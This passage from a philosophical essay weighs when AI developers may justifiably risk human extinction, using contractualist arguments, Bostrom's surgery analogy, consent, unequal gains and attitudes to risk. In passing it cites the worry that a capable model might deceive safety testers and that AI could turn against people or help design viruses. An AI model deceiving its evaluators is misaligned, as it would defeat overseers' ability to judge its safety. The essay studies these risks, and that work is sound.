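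Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable because we refuse much smaller risks elsewhere, such as in the nuclear industry. By itself, this doesn't answer Bostrom, because people accept surgery far more dangerous than any power station when leaving the disease untreated would be worse. The stronger reason for delay is that it appears to offer most of the benefit with less of the danger.

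Another alternative is to reduce the background risk directly. Governments could monitor sewage for new pathogens, filter the air in public buildings, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines faster, possibly with narrow AI tools that pose no threat of taking control. If such measures cut *b* from 2% to 1%, while a successful AI would still leave 0.5%, the limit on *a* would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%. Biodefence does nothing about nuclear war, and nobody knows how far it would reduce the chance of extinction, but a developer can't justify the risk she imposes by citing protection that people could have had without her.

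### When AI adds to the background risk

AI may also increase the risks it is supposed to remove. International Business Times reports that Hinton lists designing very nasty viruses among the ways AI could kill people. The Los Angeles Times notes that AI has already helped scientists design new viruses. That doesn't show that AI can help an untrained person make one, which also takes materials and laboratory skill, but attackers as well as defenders can use this kind of research. Scher and colleagues add that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence and give countries a reason to strike first.

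Bostrom thinks that AI systems just short of general intelligence might spread the ability to make more lethal bioweapons or raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. He expects the offsetting medical benefits to take longer, because new treatments must go through clinical trials. If death rates change sharply around the time general intelligence becomes possible, he thinks they are more likely to rise than to fall.

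Even a short rise in pandemic risk could defeat netting. Suppose that pandemics account for 1.5 points of the 2% background risk, spread evenly over forty years. If AI made them ten times as likely for five years, before better defences arrived, this would add about 1.7 points. *r* would then be about 2.2% instead of 0.5%, which is more than the 2% that people faced without AI, so netting would fail even if there were no chance of an AI turning against people.

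If a terrorist uses AI to make a virus, we could attribute the deaths to AI or to the pandemic. In a similar disagreement, some experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others regarded the remaining dangers as largely separate from AI. Netting doesn't require us to settle who or what caused the deaths. It compares a person's total risk if AI is built with their total risk if it isn't, so any danger that exists only because someone built AI has to count against building it.

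More troublingly, early systems may make later ones easier to justify. Suppose that weak but widely available AI raises the background risk from 2% to 4%, and that superintelligence would cut it to 0.5%. The limit on *a* rises from 1.5% to about 3.5%. Developers would then be permitted to take a more dangerous gamble because they had raised the background risk themselves. Bostrom makes the related point that a more dangerous period just before launch is a reason to keep that period short.

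Frick's decomposition test, which judges each step at the time someone takes it, gives a reasonable answer here. Releasing the weak AI would fail the test if it only doubled everyone's risk. The hope of repairing the damage later wouldn't change that unless the repair was part of a plan that improved everyone's odds from the start. Once the damage is done, though, the people living with a 4% risk are better off with superintelligence, provided there is no safer way to help them. Refusing it to punish the developers would only leave everyone else in danger. The earlier wrong doesn't make the later step impermissible, but it is a good reason to judge the whole series of steps before taking the first one.

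### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Extinction is a small part of the catastrophic risk from pandemics and nuclear war, but a larger part of the risk from AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, as Hadshar reports. They thought it about fifty times less likely to kill everyone. They gave biological catastrophes, natural ones included, a 1.8% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity, also far above their estimate for extinction. For AI, they put the chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13%, and the chance of killing everyone at about a sixth of that.

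This helps the case for AI in one way. A person killed in a nuclear war loses her life whether or not other people survive, so her prospect should include *every* catastrophe that might kill her. Thorstad recalls Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because of the future lives it would prevent. But for someone alive today, the risk of death is almost the same in both.

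We can redo the netting calculation for an average person's risk of death, supposing for illustration that a catastrophe with survivors kills a quarter of humanity. On the superforecasters' numbers, her risk is about 1.45% from nuclear war and pandemics and about 0.8% from AI. Netting only extinction risks failed on these numbers, but netting all risks of death succeeds if AI removes more than about 56% of the risk from nuclear war and pandemics. It still fails on the 2026 forecasts, where the danger from AI is larger than all the other dangers combined and rapid progress doesn't seem to reduce the others. So the result depends heavily on whose forecast we use and how much protection AI would bring.

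The average person's risk is a poor guide for a contractualist, however, because catastrophes that leave survivors don't threaten everyone equally. People who live in a likely nuclear target face more danger than people on a distant island, who may also escape a pandemic if their island can close its harbors. AI that removed these dangers would protect some people much more than others, while the added risk of extinction would fall on everyone.

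Suppose there is a 4% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 40% of the people in the target region, where one in five people live, and 5% of everyone else. Advanced AI would prevent the war but carries a 0.8% risk of extinction.

| Group | Risk without AI | Risk with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target region, one in five people | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8 points lower |
| Everywhere else, four in five people | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.6 points higher |

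AI quadruples the risk of death for most people and, across a population of eight billion, raises the expected number of deaths from about 38 million to 64 million. Yet if we compare complaints one by one and make no distinction between endangering people and failing to protect them, we should build the AI. Someone in the target region has a complaint of 0.8 percentage points against being left exposed to the war, while nobody elsewhere has a complaint of more than 0.6 percentage points against the AI. The ex ante contractualist and the utilitarian agreed when everyone shared the same risks, but here the contractualist accepts more expected deaths than the utilitarian would.

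An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that *somebody* will have them would be more permissive still. She would compare the 4% chance that someone dies in the war if we don't build AI with the 0.8% chance that everyone dies if we do, and she would build it. She would do the same at any extinction risk below 4%, even though the war would spare 88% of humanity. Her indifference to how many people die is much harder to accept when the numbers are this large.

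Partial aggregation gives a more sensible verdict. A 0.6-point increase in the risk of death is surely relevant to a 0.8-point reduction, so we can add the complaints. For every person in the target region there are four people elsewhere, whose combined complaint is 2.4 points against her 0.8, so we shouldn't build the AI.

In reality, people far from the bombs would also gain something from preventing a nuclear war. A large war could ruin harvests and trade everywhere, and living through the aftermath might be terrible. Counting these harms would reduce the inequality between the groups, but would eliminate it only if the survivors lost about as much as the dead. The inequality would also be smaller if chance decided who survived, as it might in some pandemics. But we already know where people live, so a developer who claims to be lowering everyone's risk would have to show that risk is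 lower both on the island and in the target region.

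## Unequal gains among the old, the young and the sick

Netting leaves developers so little room because pandemics and nuclear war cause only a small share of deaths. Most people die of illness and old age, and an AI that cured these would be worth a much bigger gamble. In his paper, Bostrom considers only people now alive and makes the strongest case that this gamble is in their interest.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

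Bostrom thinks building advanced AI is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, to which critics often compare it. A patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months, with a slowly rising daily risk of a fatal attack. A bypass operation might kill her, but if it works she gains many years in better health. On his view we are all in her position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

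His simplest test compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

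(1 − *x*) · 1400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would fall to about 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

On these assumptions, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97%. He has since said that he doesn't offer that figure as an acceptable risk, and the test ignores much that matters, including how the gains are distributed.

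The limit is so high almost entirely because AI would cure ageing. An average of 40 more years of life corresponds to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. The 2% background risk of extinction used in the earlier calculation comes to about 0.05% a year, a fiftieth of that. If AI removed only this risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.8, and the limit on *x* would be about 2%. If AI cured ageing but left the extinction risk unchanged, life expectancy would be about 820 years and the limit would still be 95%. So a developer who relies on the 97% is mainly offering people a medical treatment, and protection from pandemics and war adds very little.

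In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarizes it, the economist Charles Jones considers how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner can tolerate a much larger total risk, because people then stand to gain extra years of life, the same kind of good they are risking. Someone who is already comfortable would gain little from more money alone and could lose everything by dying.

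### Caution and delay

Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom therefore also considers people who are averse to risk, and who value each extra year a little less than the one before. Separately, he considers people who discount the future, caring less about a year the further away it is. Applying his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching gives the following limits, with each row adding an assumption to the one above:

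| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years, every year equally valuable | 97% |
| 3% annual discount rate | 44% |
| Moderate risk aversion | 35% |
| Life twice as good after the launch | 61% |

Discounting makes the largest difference. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The 97% limit therefore holds only if people care as much about a year in the distant future as about next year. The higher limit in the last row depends on a guess about how good life would be.

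People might also do better by waiting. In the basic model, without discounting, each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, Bostrom finds that someone facing a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and someone facing a 50% risk just over nine years. Both would then launch at a risk of about 19%. In the earlier calculation, which had the same rate of safety progress but no cure for ageing, it was best to wait until the risk was about 0.4%. Adding the other assumptions in the table changes the 19% figure only slightly, to about 18% for someone who starts at 20% and 21% for someone who starts at 50%.

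The average person would lose relatively little by waiting longer. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader reran the basic model with a 20% risk and found that waiting 11 years instead of eight months would cut life expectancy by only a tenth, from 1,120 years to 1,008. After 11 years, the risk at launch would be about 6%. But the 1,008-year average includes the roughly one person in four who would die during the wait.

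Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine would also make it better for people now alive to wait longer. He imagines that we became confident of slowing age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then expose a person to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. Another reader objected that Bostrom treats this possibility as a side case without estimating how likely it is. His figures do seem too favorable to an early launch if other research could achieve much of the same benefit.

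### One gamble for two people

Individuals also differ greatly from the 40-year average. Suppose a 35-year-old woman has 55 years left and an 80-year-old man has 8. AI will give each of them another 20 years if it succeeds and kill them both if it fails. The launch is in her interest if (1 − *x*) · 75 is greater than 55, which means a risk below about 27%. It is in his interest if (1 − *x*) · 28 is greater than 8, which means a risk below about 71%.

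When *x* is below 27%, both benefit from the launch. Above that, she would be better off without it, and an ex ante contractualist has to compare their complaints. Measured in expected years of life, her complaint against launching is 75*x* − 20 and his complaint against not launching is 20 − 28*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 40/103, or about 39%.

| Risk of extinction | Her expected gain or loss | His expected gain or loss | Does the strongest complaint permit the launch? |
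|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years gained | 14.4 years gained | Yes |
| 35% | 6.3 years lost | 10.2 years gained | Yes |
| 50% | 17.5 years lost | 6 years gained | No |

Between 27% and 39%, the view permits a launch that shortens the young woman's expected life, so it can permit launches that don't benefit everyone. Frick could tell each child that Vaccine 2 was her own best bet. A developer can't tell the young woman the same about AI, only that the old man would lose more without the launch than she loses with it. Netting seemed attractive because no one had to bear a burden for someone else's sake, but here the young woman bears one for the old man's.

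If we counted her complaint double because the developer endangers her but only fails to help him, the limit would fall to about 34%. Extra weight can't lower the limit below 27%, since she has no complaint below that point.

The limit of 39% also stays the same however many people are in each position. Suppose there are nine people like her for every one like him. At a risk of 35%, these ten people together would lose about 46 expected years, and a utilitarian would refuse any risk above about 28%. The contractualist would still accept a risk of up to 39%. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so young people do outnumber the old.

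An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability is more cautious in this example. If the launch fails, the largest loss is the young woman's 55 years. If nobody launches, each person misses the 20 years that a successful launch would have brought. The contractualist therefore compares 55*x* with 20 · (1 − *x*), which gives a limit of 27%, the same as the young woman's. The two kinds of contractualist disagree here because the stakes are unequal. But the ex post view doesn't always protect the young woman. If AI gave the old man 40 extra years instead of 20, the ex post limit would rise to about 42%, while hers would stay at 27%.

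Unequal lifespans also make it difficult to justify waiting. Suppose the risk today is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the developer waits seven years, the risk falls below 10%. The young woman can then expect 68.5 more years instead of the 60 she would get from a launch today, and the old man can expect 26 instead of 22.4. But a third person is in hospital and will die tomorrow. If a launch today could save her, it would give her 16 expected years, and she would lose all of them if the launch were delayed by even a day. The young woman gains only 8.5 years from the seven-year wait, and less than two days from a one-day wait. If we compare complaints one by one, the patient's is the strongest, and we should launch today.

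Strict one-against-one comparison never seems to allow waiting, because there will be another such patient tomorrow. The same problem arises in Curran's case of ten patients, where one near-certain death outweighs each person's share in a common danger. It is very hard to believe that a single patient could justify doubling humanity's risk of extinction.

A contractualist could answer that cures take time. In Bostrom's basic model, death rates fall as soon as AI launches, although he notes elsewhere that new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. If that takes ten years, someone who will die tomorrow gains nothing from a launch today. Some people will still miss the cure because of a day's delay, but nobody can say who they are, and each person's chance of being one of them is tiny. Their complaints are therefore weak, and the safety gained by waiting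 can outweigh them. But the old man with 8 years left would also die before the treatment reached him. He would bear the risk of the launch without any benefit, so he would have a complaint against it however small the risk.

### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favors speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and those near death can't wait for better odds. A contractualist could likewise give more weight to complaints from people who are worse off. In the example, doubling the weight of the old man's complaint would raise the limit from 39% to about 46%.

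It isn't obvious, though, that the old man is worse off. He has fewer years left, but he has already lived 45 years longer than the young woman. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total lengths of people's lives than the years they have already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived for less time, and comparing total lengths makes the two claims equal.

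He adds that in rich countries, people now around 80 probably have the shortest total life expectancy, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. This gives old people some priority, but perhaps not much. The young woman can expect to live to 90 and the old man to 88, and that two-year difference hardly justifies doubling the weight of his complaint.

The argument is stronger for people in poor countries. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower there than in the richest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average *remaining* years but, according to Bostrom, doesn't close it. A poor person may also gain more from each year if AI makes everyone rich.

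However, we could relieve much poverty and disease without risking anyone's life. If rich countries could pay for bed nets and clean water now, a poor person's strongest complaint may be that those countries haven't. It would be odd for a developer to cite that person's poverty as a reason to endanger everyone else. This argument doesn't apply to ageing, which nobody can cure yet.

The poor may also not receive their share. Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that the country leading AI development, or the people involved in a successful launch, would benefit more than others. One commenter on the paper thought it more likely that powerful people would control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. The 97% calculation treats failure as immediate death, which it values at zero, so including any outcome worse than death would lower the limit. The people with the least power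 now would presumably be the most exposed to this danger, and they may have more to lose than the argument for speed assumes.

### A full cup

One reply to the argument for speed is that dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer than that doesn't make a person significantly better off. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best time to launch significantly later, because the young would have much more to lose than the old, and long lives after the launch would be worth much less.

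The full-cup view, applied strictly and ignoring any improvement in the quality of life, reverses the verdict on the young woman and the old man. She is 35, so a failed launch would take away the 35 years until she is seventy, while a successful one would only add years that don't count. She therefore has a complaint against a launch, however small the risk. The old man has nothing to gain or lose, so he has no complaint against forgoing it.

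But the view still permits some risk if some people will die young without AI. Suppose a 10-year-old has one year to live, and AI would again add 20 years. Her complaint against not launching is 20 − 21*x*, and the young woman's complaint against launching is 35*x*. Launching is then permissible up to a risk of about 36%, close to the original 39%. So the full-cup view may not slow AI down much, and its main effect may be that the case for launching rests on a sick child's claim instead of an old man's.

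Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the things that usually come with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing health. If AI restored people's youthful health and their friends and families were still alive, another decade could be as valuable at eighty as at thirty. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

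This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that late years have little value, but it doesn't settle whose claim comes first. We can accept that the old man has every reason to want another 20 years and still think the young woman has a stronger claim to reach seventy. This is roughly the "fair innings" view in bioethics, which Bostrom distinguishes from the full cup because it concerns fairness between people. A contractualist could use it to give the young woman's complaint extra weight, but would need some independent reason for how much to add.

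### Years of life and what people want

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 reply to Bostrom, objects that Bostrom's models focus on well-being and mostly ignore what people prefer. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Overriding her preference on the grounds that she misunderstands her own interests would be a kind of paternalism, and he is unwilling to accept it when the result may be a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also criticizes Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent, which is a separate question from whether the gamble is a good one.

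Jan Kulveit, commenting on Bostrom's paper, similarly points out that people want their children to have happy lives, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think the paper's standpoint is correct all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. The paper does consider concern for family. A grandfather may want a later launch for his grandchildren's sake, but his children may want an earlier one for his sake, and Bostrom suspects these wishes roughly cancel out.

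The example partly supports him. Suppose the young woman and the old man are granddaughter and grandfather, and each cares about the other's years half as much as about their own. Her limit rises from 27% to about 34% and his falls from 71% to about 46%, but their complaints are still equally strong at 39%. Their concern for each other makes them disagree less without changing what the contractualist permits. This is true only because they care about each other equally. If he cares more about her than she does about him, as grandparents often do, the contractualist's limit will be lower.

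Haggstrom has no survey to support his guess about the average person, and people's first answers to a question this strange may not be very reliable. A contractualist also doesn't have to accept every preference, since Scanlon's generic reasons leave out individual tastes. But caring about one's children, or finding a familiar world worth living in, is common. A calculation that counts only years of life, even very good ones, may therefore overestimate the risk that it is reasonable to ask the young woman to accept.

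## Imposing a beneficial gamble without consent

Frick's case for Vaccine 2 concerns young children, and nobody can usefully ask a young child whether she would rather risk death or paralysis. Someone has to decide for her, and it seems right to choose what is best for her. But most people whom advanced AI would endanger are adults, and an adult may object to a gamble that is good for her simply because nobody asked her.

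Suppose a woman is under anaesthetic for a knee operation when the surgeon finds a weak blood vessel that has a 4% chance of killing her. Repairing it on the spot carries a 1% risk of death but would cut the danger from the vessel to 2%, so her total risk would fall from 4% to just under 3%, as in the first example of netting. The repair is not urgent, and he could easily wake her and ask. If he goes ahead without asking, he wrongs her, even though he improves her prospects and even if the repair succeeds.

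If she had arrived unconscious and bleeding to death, he should simply have done what was best for her. The odds could be the same in both cases, but in the original case she was able to decide for herself. So a risk to someone isn't always justified just because it is in their interest. Premise 2 of the argument for netting leaves this out, because it measures complaints by people's prospects, and hers have improved.

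Scanlon's own test is broader. It doesn't require anyone's actual agreement, but a patient could surely reject a principle that lets surgeons repair whatever they like while she is asleep.

### Why people want to choose

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon explains what he calls the value of choice by giving three reasons for wanting what happens to us to depend on our own choices. Choosing usually gets us what we like, which is why diners want a menu. A choice can also express something about the chooser, so a husband may want to pick his wife's anniversary present himself even if a friend has better taste. Finally, being refused a choice that other adults get to make can be demeaning.

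The first reason is fairly weak for AI, since few people can judge how dangerous a new system is. The other two seem stronger. Many people would want a say in whether to build machines more capable than any human, whatever the odds, and they may find it insulting if a few executives decide for them.

Scanlon thinks it can be permissible to expose people to a risk they haven't chosen. He imagines town officials who have to move hazardous waste from a dump near people's homes. Digging it up will release dangerous chemicals into the air, but if they leave it there, it will eventually seep into the water supply. This case is very close to netting. Scanlon thinks the officials may go ahead if they take enough precautions, such as fencing off the site and warning people to stay away. Someone who ignores the warnings and gets hurt may have no complaint, even though she never agreed to the risk,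 because the officials gave her a good enough chance to protect herself.

A developer can't give people the chance to avoid the risk, because nobody can keep away from an AI that kills everyone. So her justification has to rest more heavily on the odds and on how she reached the decision.

James Lenman, in *Contractualism and Risk Imposition* (2008), defends mutual constraint as an approach to ordinary risks. Roughly, each of us may get on with our lives if we take as much care not to hurt others as we expect them to take not to hurt us. A driver doesn't need permission from every pedestrian on her route, but she does have to slow down for them, as other drivers do for her. This approach is hard to apply to AI development, because a handful of companies can expose eight billion people to a risk of extinction, and hardly any of those people can impose a comparable risk in return.

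It is also unclear what taking care would involve. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that the safety tests companies run before releasing a model can't establish that it is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet, and a sufficiently capable model might deceive the testers.

Rahul Kumar's 2015 article *Risking and Wronging* explains how a risk can wrong someone it never harms. According to the summary of his contractualist account in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, one person wrongs another by not treating her as someone with the standing to be owed justification. A driver who races within an inch of a cyclist wrongs him even without hitting him. Similarly, a developer who takes an unjustifiable gamble with everyone's life wrongs everyone, even if the gamble succeeds and cures them all. This leaves open whether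 "it was in your interest" is a sufficient justification, though for the surgeon it clearly isn't.

Other philosophers say such risks are wrong because a risk is itself a harm, or because it impedes the person's autonomy. Parr and Slavny (2019) object in *What's Wrong with Risk?* that both accounts leave out how closely the reasons against risking an act resemble the reasons against the act itself. That seems right about the surgeon. If the repair killed the woman, he would have killed someone who never agreed to the danger, and we can object to his taking a 1% risk of this on much the same grounds.

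### From one patient to eight billion

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree, but at least the driver asks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking with GPT-5, which was about to be released. Häggström grants that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes. He still thinks Altman had a greater duty of restraint than the driver, because far more lives were at stake and nobody could reliably estimate the risk.

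In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto over her own treatment, but in a project that affects everyone, it would give each person a veto over what happens to everyone else, and almost no large project could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic rather than unanimous consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

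A universal veto would also let one person keep everyone else in danger. Suppose a hospital can treat a ward of 100 patients only by releasing a gas through the whole ward. The gas has a 1% chance of killing them all, but it would lower each patient's total risk of death from 4% to just under 3%. Ninety-nine patients want the gas, and one refuses. If her refusal is decisive, the other 99 are left with the 4% risk, which they never consented to either. If every option that leaves people in danger needed unanimous consent, both releasing the gas and doing nothing would be forbidden. A defender of the veto has to say that we need consent for dangers we create but not for dangers we fail to remove.

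*Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp 2015) quotes and criticizes a less demanding criterion from Hansson. It permits exposing someone to a risk if the risk is part of a "justice-seeking" social practice that works to her advantage and that she accepts by using its benefits. She must also have as much influence over her exposure as every similarly exposed person can have without losing those benefits. Morgan-Knapp objects, with some reason, that the appeal to justice makes the criterion nearly circular. But the demand for equal influence is useful when everyone shares a risk equally, because it suggests something like a vote and clearly rules out leaving the decision to the developers.

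Most of the leading companies are based in the United States, where only about one person in 24 lives. An American election could show that Americans accept the risk, but everyone else would be just as exposed. An international agreement would be better, although many governments don't represent their people very well. Even a perfect global vote wouldn't replace justification to each person. If a majority of old people voted for a launch that was a bad bet for the young, a young woman could no longer say that nobody had asked her, but she could still say that the old voters were endangering her for their own benefit.

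We would also need to know what people had agreed to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that someone would accept in exchange for continuing to develop AI. He puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other threats, which is an argument for netting. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

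### A surgeon who adds one danger to remove another

The earlier worry remains that endangering people may be harder to justify than failing to protect them. Philippa Foot illustrates its appeal with two rescues. In one, drivers are hurrying to save five people from the tide and pass a sixth who also needs saving. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on a narrow road. They may drive on in the first case but not in the second, although driving on would leave one person dead and five alive in both.

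In the running example, AI adds a 1% risk and removes about two percentage points of background risk, so the benefit no longer outweighs the added risk if each point of added risk counts more than about twice as much as a point of removed risk.

The surgeon case is a good test of whether it should. Suppose that this time he wakes the woman, explains the odds, and she agrees to the repair. He didn't cause the weak vessel, and he will have killed her if the repair goes wrong. Yet nobody would tell him to wait for better odds for that reason. Nor would we double the weight we give the operation's risk if she were unconscious and needed help at once. When both risks fall on the same patient, doctors seem to be right to subtract the risk of the operation from the risk of leaving the vessel alone.

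This is probably because she benefits from the repair, whereas the person trapped on the road in Foot's example gets nothing from the rescue. But if the woman refuses the repair, the surgeon must leave the vessel alone, even if that means allowing a death he could probably have prevented.

The difference between doing and allowing doesn't defeat netting by itself, but it makes consent much more important. Only people who accept the gamble give up their special complaint about being endangered. A developer can't answer the complaint of those who reject it just by pointing out that a pandemic might have killed them, and she can't limit the danger to people who agree.

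A person's refusal seems to raise the benefit that a shared risk has to bring, without being an absolute veto. If the gas lowers everyone's risk by only one point, the refusing patient on the ward might reasonably prevail. But if she and the other 99 patients would almost certainly die without it, it is hard to believe that she could condemn them all. Contractualists have no obvious way to say how much greater the benefit must be when someone refuses.

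A surgeon in an emergency may operate without asking only because the patient can't answer, waiting would be dangerous, and the surgeon is acting for the patient's sake. An AI developer who compares herself to this surgeon is in a different position, because people can answer questions about AI, waiting may well improve their odds, and it is doubtful whether a company that expects to make a fortune is acting for their sake.

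### Profits that go to someone else

Morgan-Knapp argues that contractualists should permit a risky activity only if no one can expect to lose from it. In his example, a gas company can pay more for a well casing that is less likely to leak into the groundwater. A regulator who adds up everyone's costs and benefits might allow a cheaper casing because the savings to the company, its investors and its customers outweigh the danger to the neighbors. But on Morgan-Knapp's view, those savings can't justify the extra risk to the neighbors if they get none of them, so the company will probably have to build a safer well.

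A developer's profits do not benefit the people its AI endangers. Suppose that skipping a safety test would bring a launch forward by six months and earn the company billions. To justify this to a particular person, the company can cite only what that person gains from the earlier launch, perhaps an earlier cure or six months' less exposure to pandemics.

The company could share its profits with her. Morgan-Knapp suggests, for example, that taxes on air travel could pay for better schools or medical care for Amish people like Jeb. He admits that poor people need less money to make a risk worthwhile, so companies may impose more risks on them. He replies that these people would still expect to be no worse off, and often better off. An extinction risk falls on everyone, so a company would have to make the gamble worthwhile for the rich as well as the poor, and couldn't save money by endangering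 only people who need little compensation.

We also have reason to doubt the company's own estimate of the odds because it stands to profit, just as a patient might want a second opinion if her surgeon would earn millions from the operation. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. He thinks their leaders are aware of the danger, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 10 to 25% in 2023. He suggests that they carry on because of market incentives, distrust of their rivals, confidence in their own abilities, and the belief that someone else would do it anyway, but he says these reasons don't excuse their behavior.

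### The same odds for two people

Even people with the same prospects may reasonably disagree about whether to take a gamble. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. If a gamble brings a good outcome worth *v* with probability *p* and otherwise a bad outcome worth *w*, its value to her is

*w* + *r*(*p*) · (*v* − *w*)

where *r* is her risk function, which describes how much weight she gives to each probability. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 50% chance of the good outcome counts for only 25%. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that giving it a weight of one sixth is close to the limit of reasonable caution.

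For the 35-year-old woman from the earlier example, who has 55 years left and would gain 20 from a successful launch, the acceptable risk depends heavily on her attitude:

| Weight she gives to a 50% chance of the good outcome | Highest risk she should accept |
|---|---|
| One half (expected value) | 27% |
| One quarter (*r*(*p*) = *p*²) | 14% |
| One sixth (near Buchak's limit) | 11% |

The last row assumes that *r*(*p*) is a power of *p*, here about *p*^2.6. At a 20% risk, the launch is worth 60 years to a woman who goes by expected value, but only 48 to one whose *r*(*p*) is *p*². The first woman should want the launch and the second shouldn't, though both are reasonable.

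The simplest form of netting avoids this problem. If the only question is whether a person survives, anyone who wants to live should prefer a 3% risk of death to a 4% risk, however cautious she is. Attitudes to risk matter when a developer also promises longer or better lives, as in Bostrom's comparison with surgery.

Buchak thinks that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen connects this idea with the objection to paternalism. If I substitute my attitude for yours when deciding what is best for you, I fail to treat your will as authoritative, even if I think your attitude is sensible. The surgeon therefore has another reason to ask the patient.

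It is harder to defer to a whole population. Tobey Scharding, in *Contractualism and Risk Preferences* (2020), objects that both mutual constraint and ex ante contractualism fail to account for how much people's attitudes to risk vary, so some people could reasonably reject the levels of risk these views permit. Scharding proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it.

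Averaging prevents the most timid person from vetoing everything, but it is hard to reconcile with contractualism. The average of the two women's limits is just over 20%, so a launch with a 20% risk barely passes. Yet the cautious woman loses the equivalent of seven years by her own standards, while the bolder one gains only five by hers. If we can compare these complaints at all, the cautious woman's is stronger. And if there were nine bold women for every cautious one, the average would rise to about 25%, even though the cautious woman's situation would be the same.

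Mogensen raises a related objection to Richard Pettigrew, who suggests blending people's risk functions into a single one, with more weight for the cautious, and using it to assess their *total* welfare. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok will receive money that depends on which of 100 lottery tickets someone draws:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
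| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Suppose that $1 million is worth 1 to each of them and $5 million is worth 2, and that both use *r*(*p*) = *p*². Afryea prefers F, which gives her $1 million for certain, to E, which is worth only 0.99 to her. Beom-seok also prefers F, which gives him a 10% chance of $5 million, worth 0.02, to E, which gives him an 11% chance of $1 million, worth about 0.012. But whichever ticket comes up, their total welfare is the same under both gambles. A rule that applies one collective risk function to the total therefore ranks E and F equally, and would let us choose E even though both of them prefer F.

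Pettigrew replies that we have to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, not the resulting decision. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive because we could defend E and F equally well in this way, though Afryea and Beom-seok want only one of them. He thinks respecting people's attitudes to risk means judging each person's prospect by her own attitude before combining the results. An ex ante contractualist can accept the first step, but she will compare the resulting complaints instead of adding them up. A consequentialist who judges gambles only by their outcomes can't accept Mogensen's approach, because E and F produce equally good outcomes whichever ticket comes up.

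Mogensen objects to extending this deference to people who may never exist, because he thinks a person has no defined prospect under a gamble if she doesn't exist in some of its outcomes. His objection doesn't apply to deferring to people who already exist.

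## People not yet born and the non-identity problem

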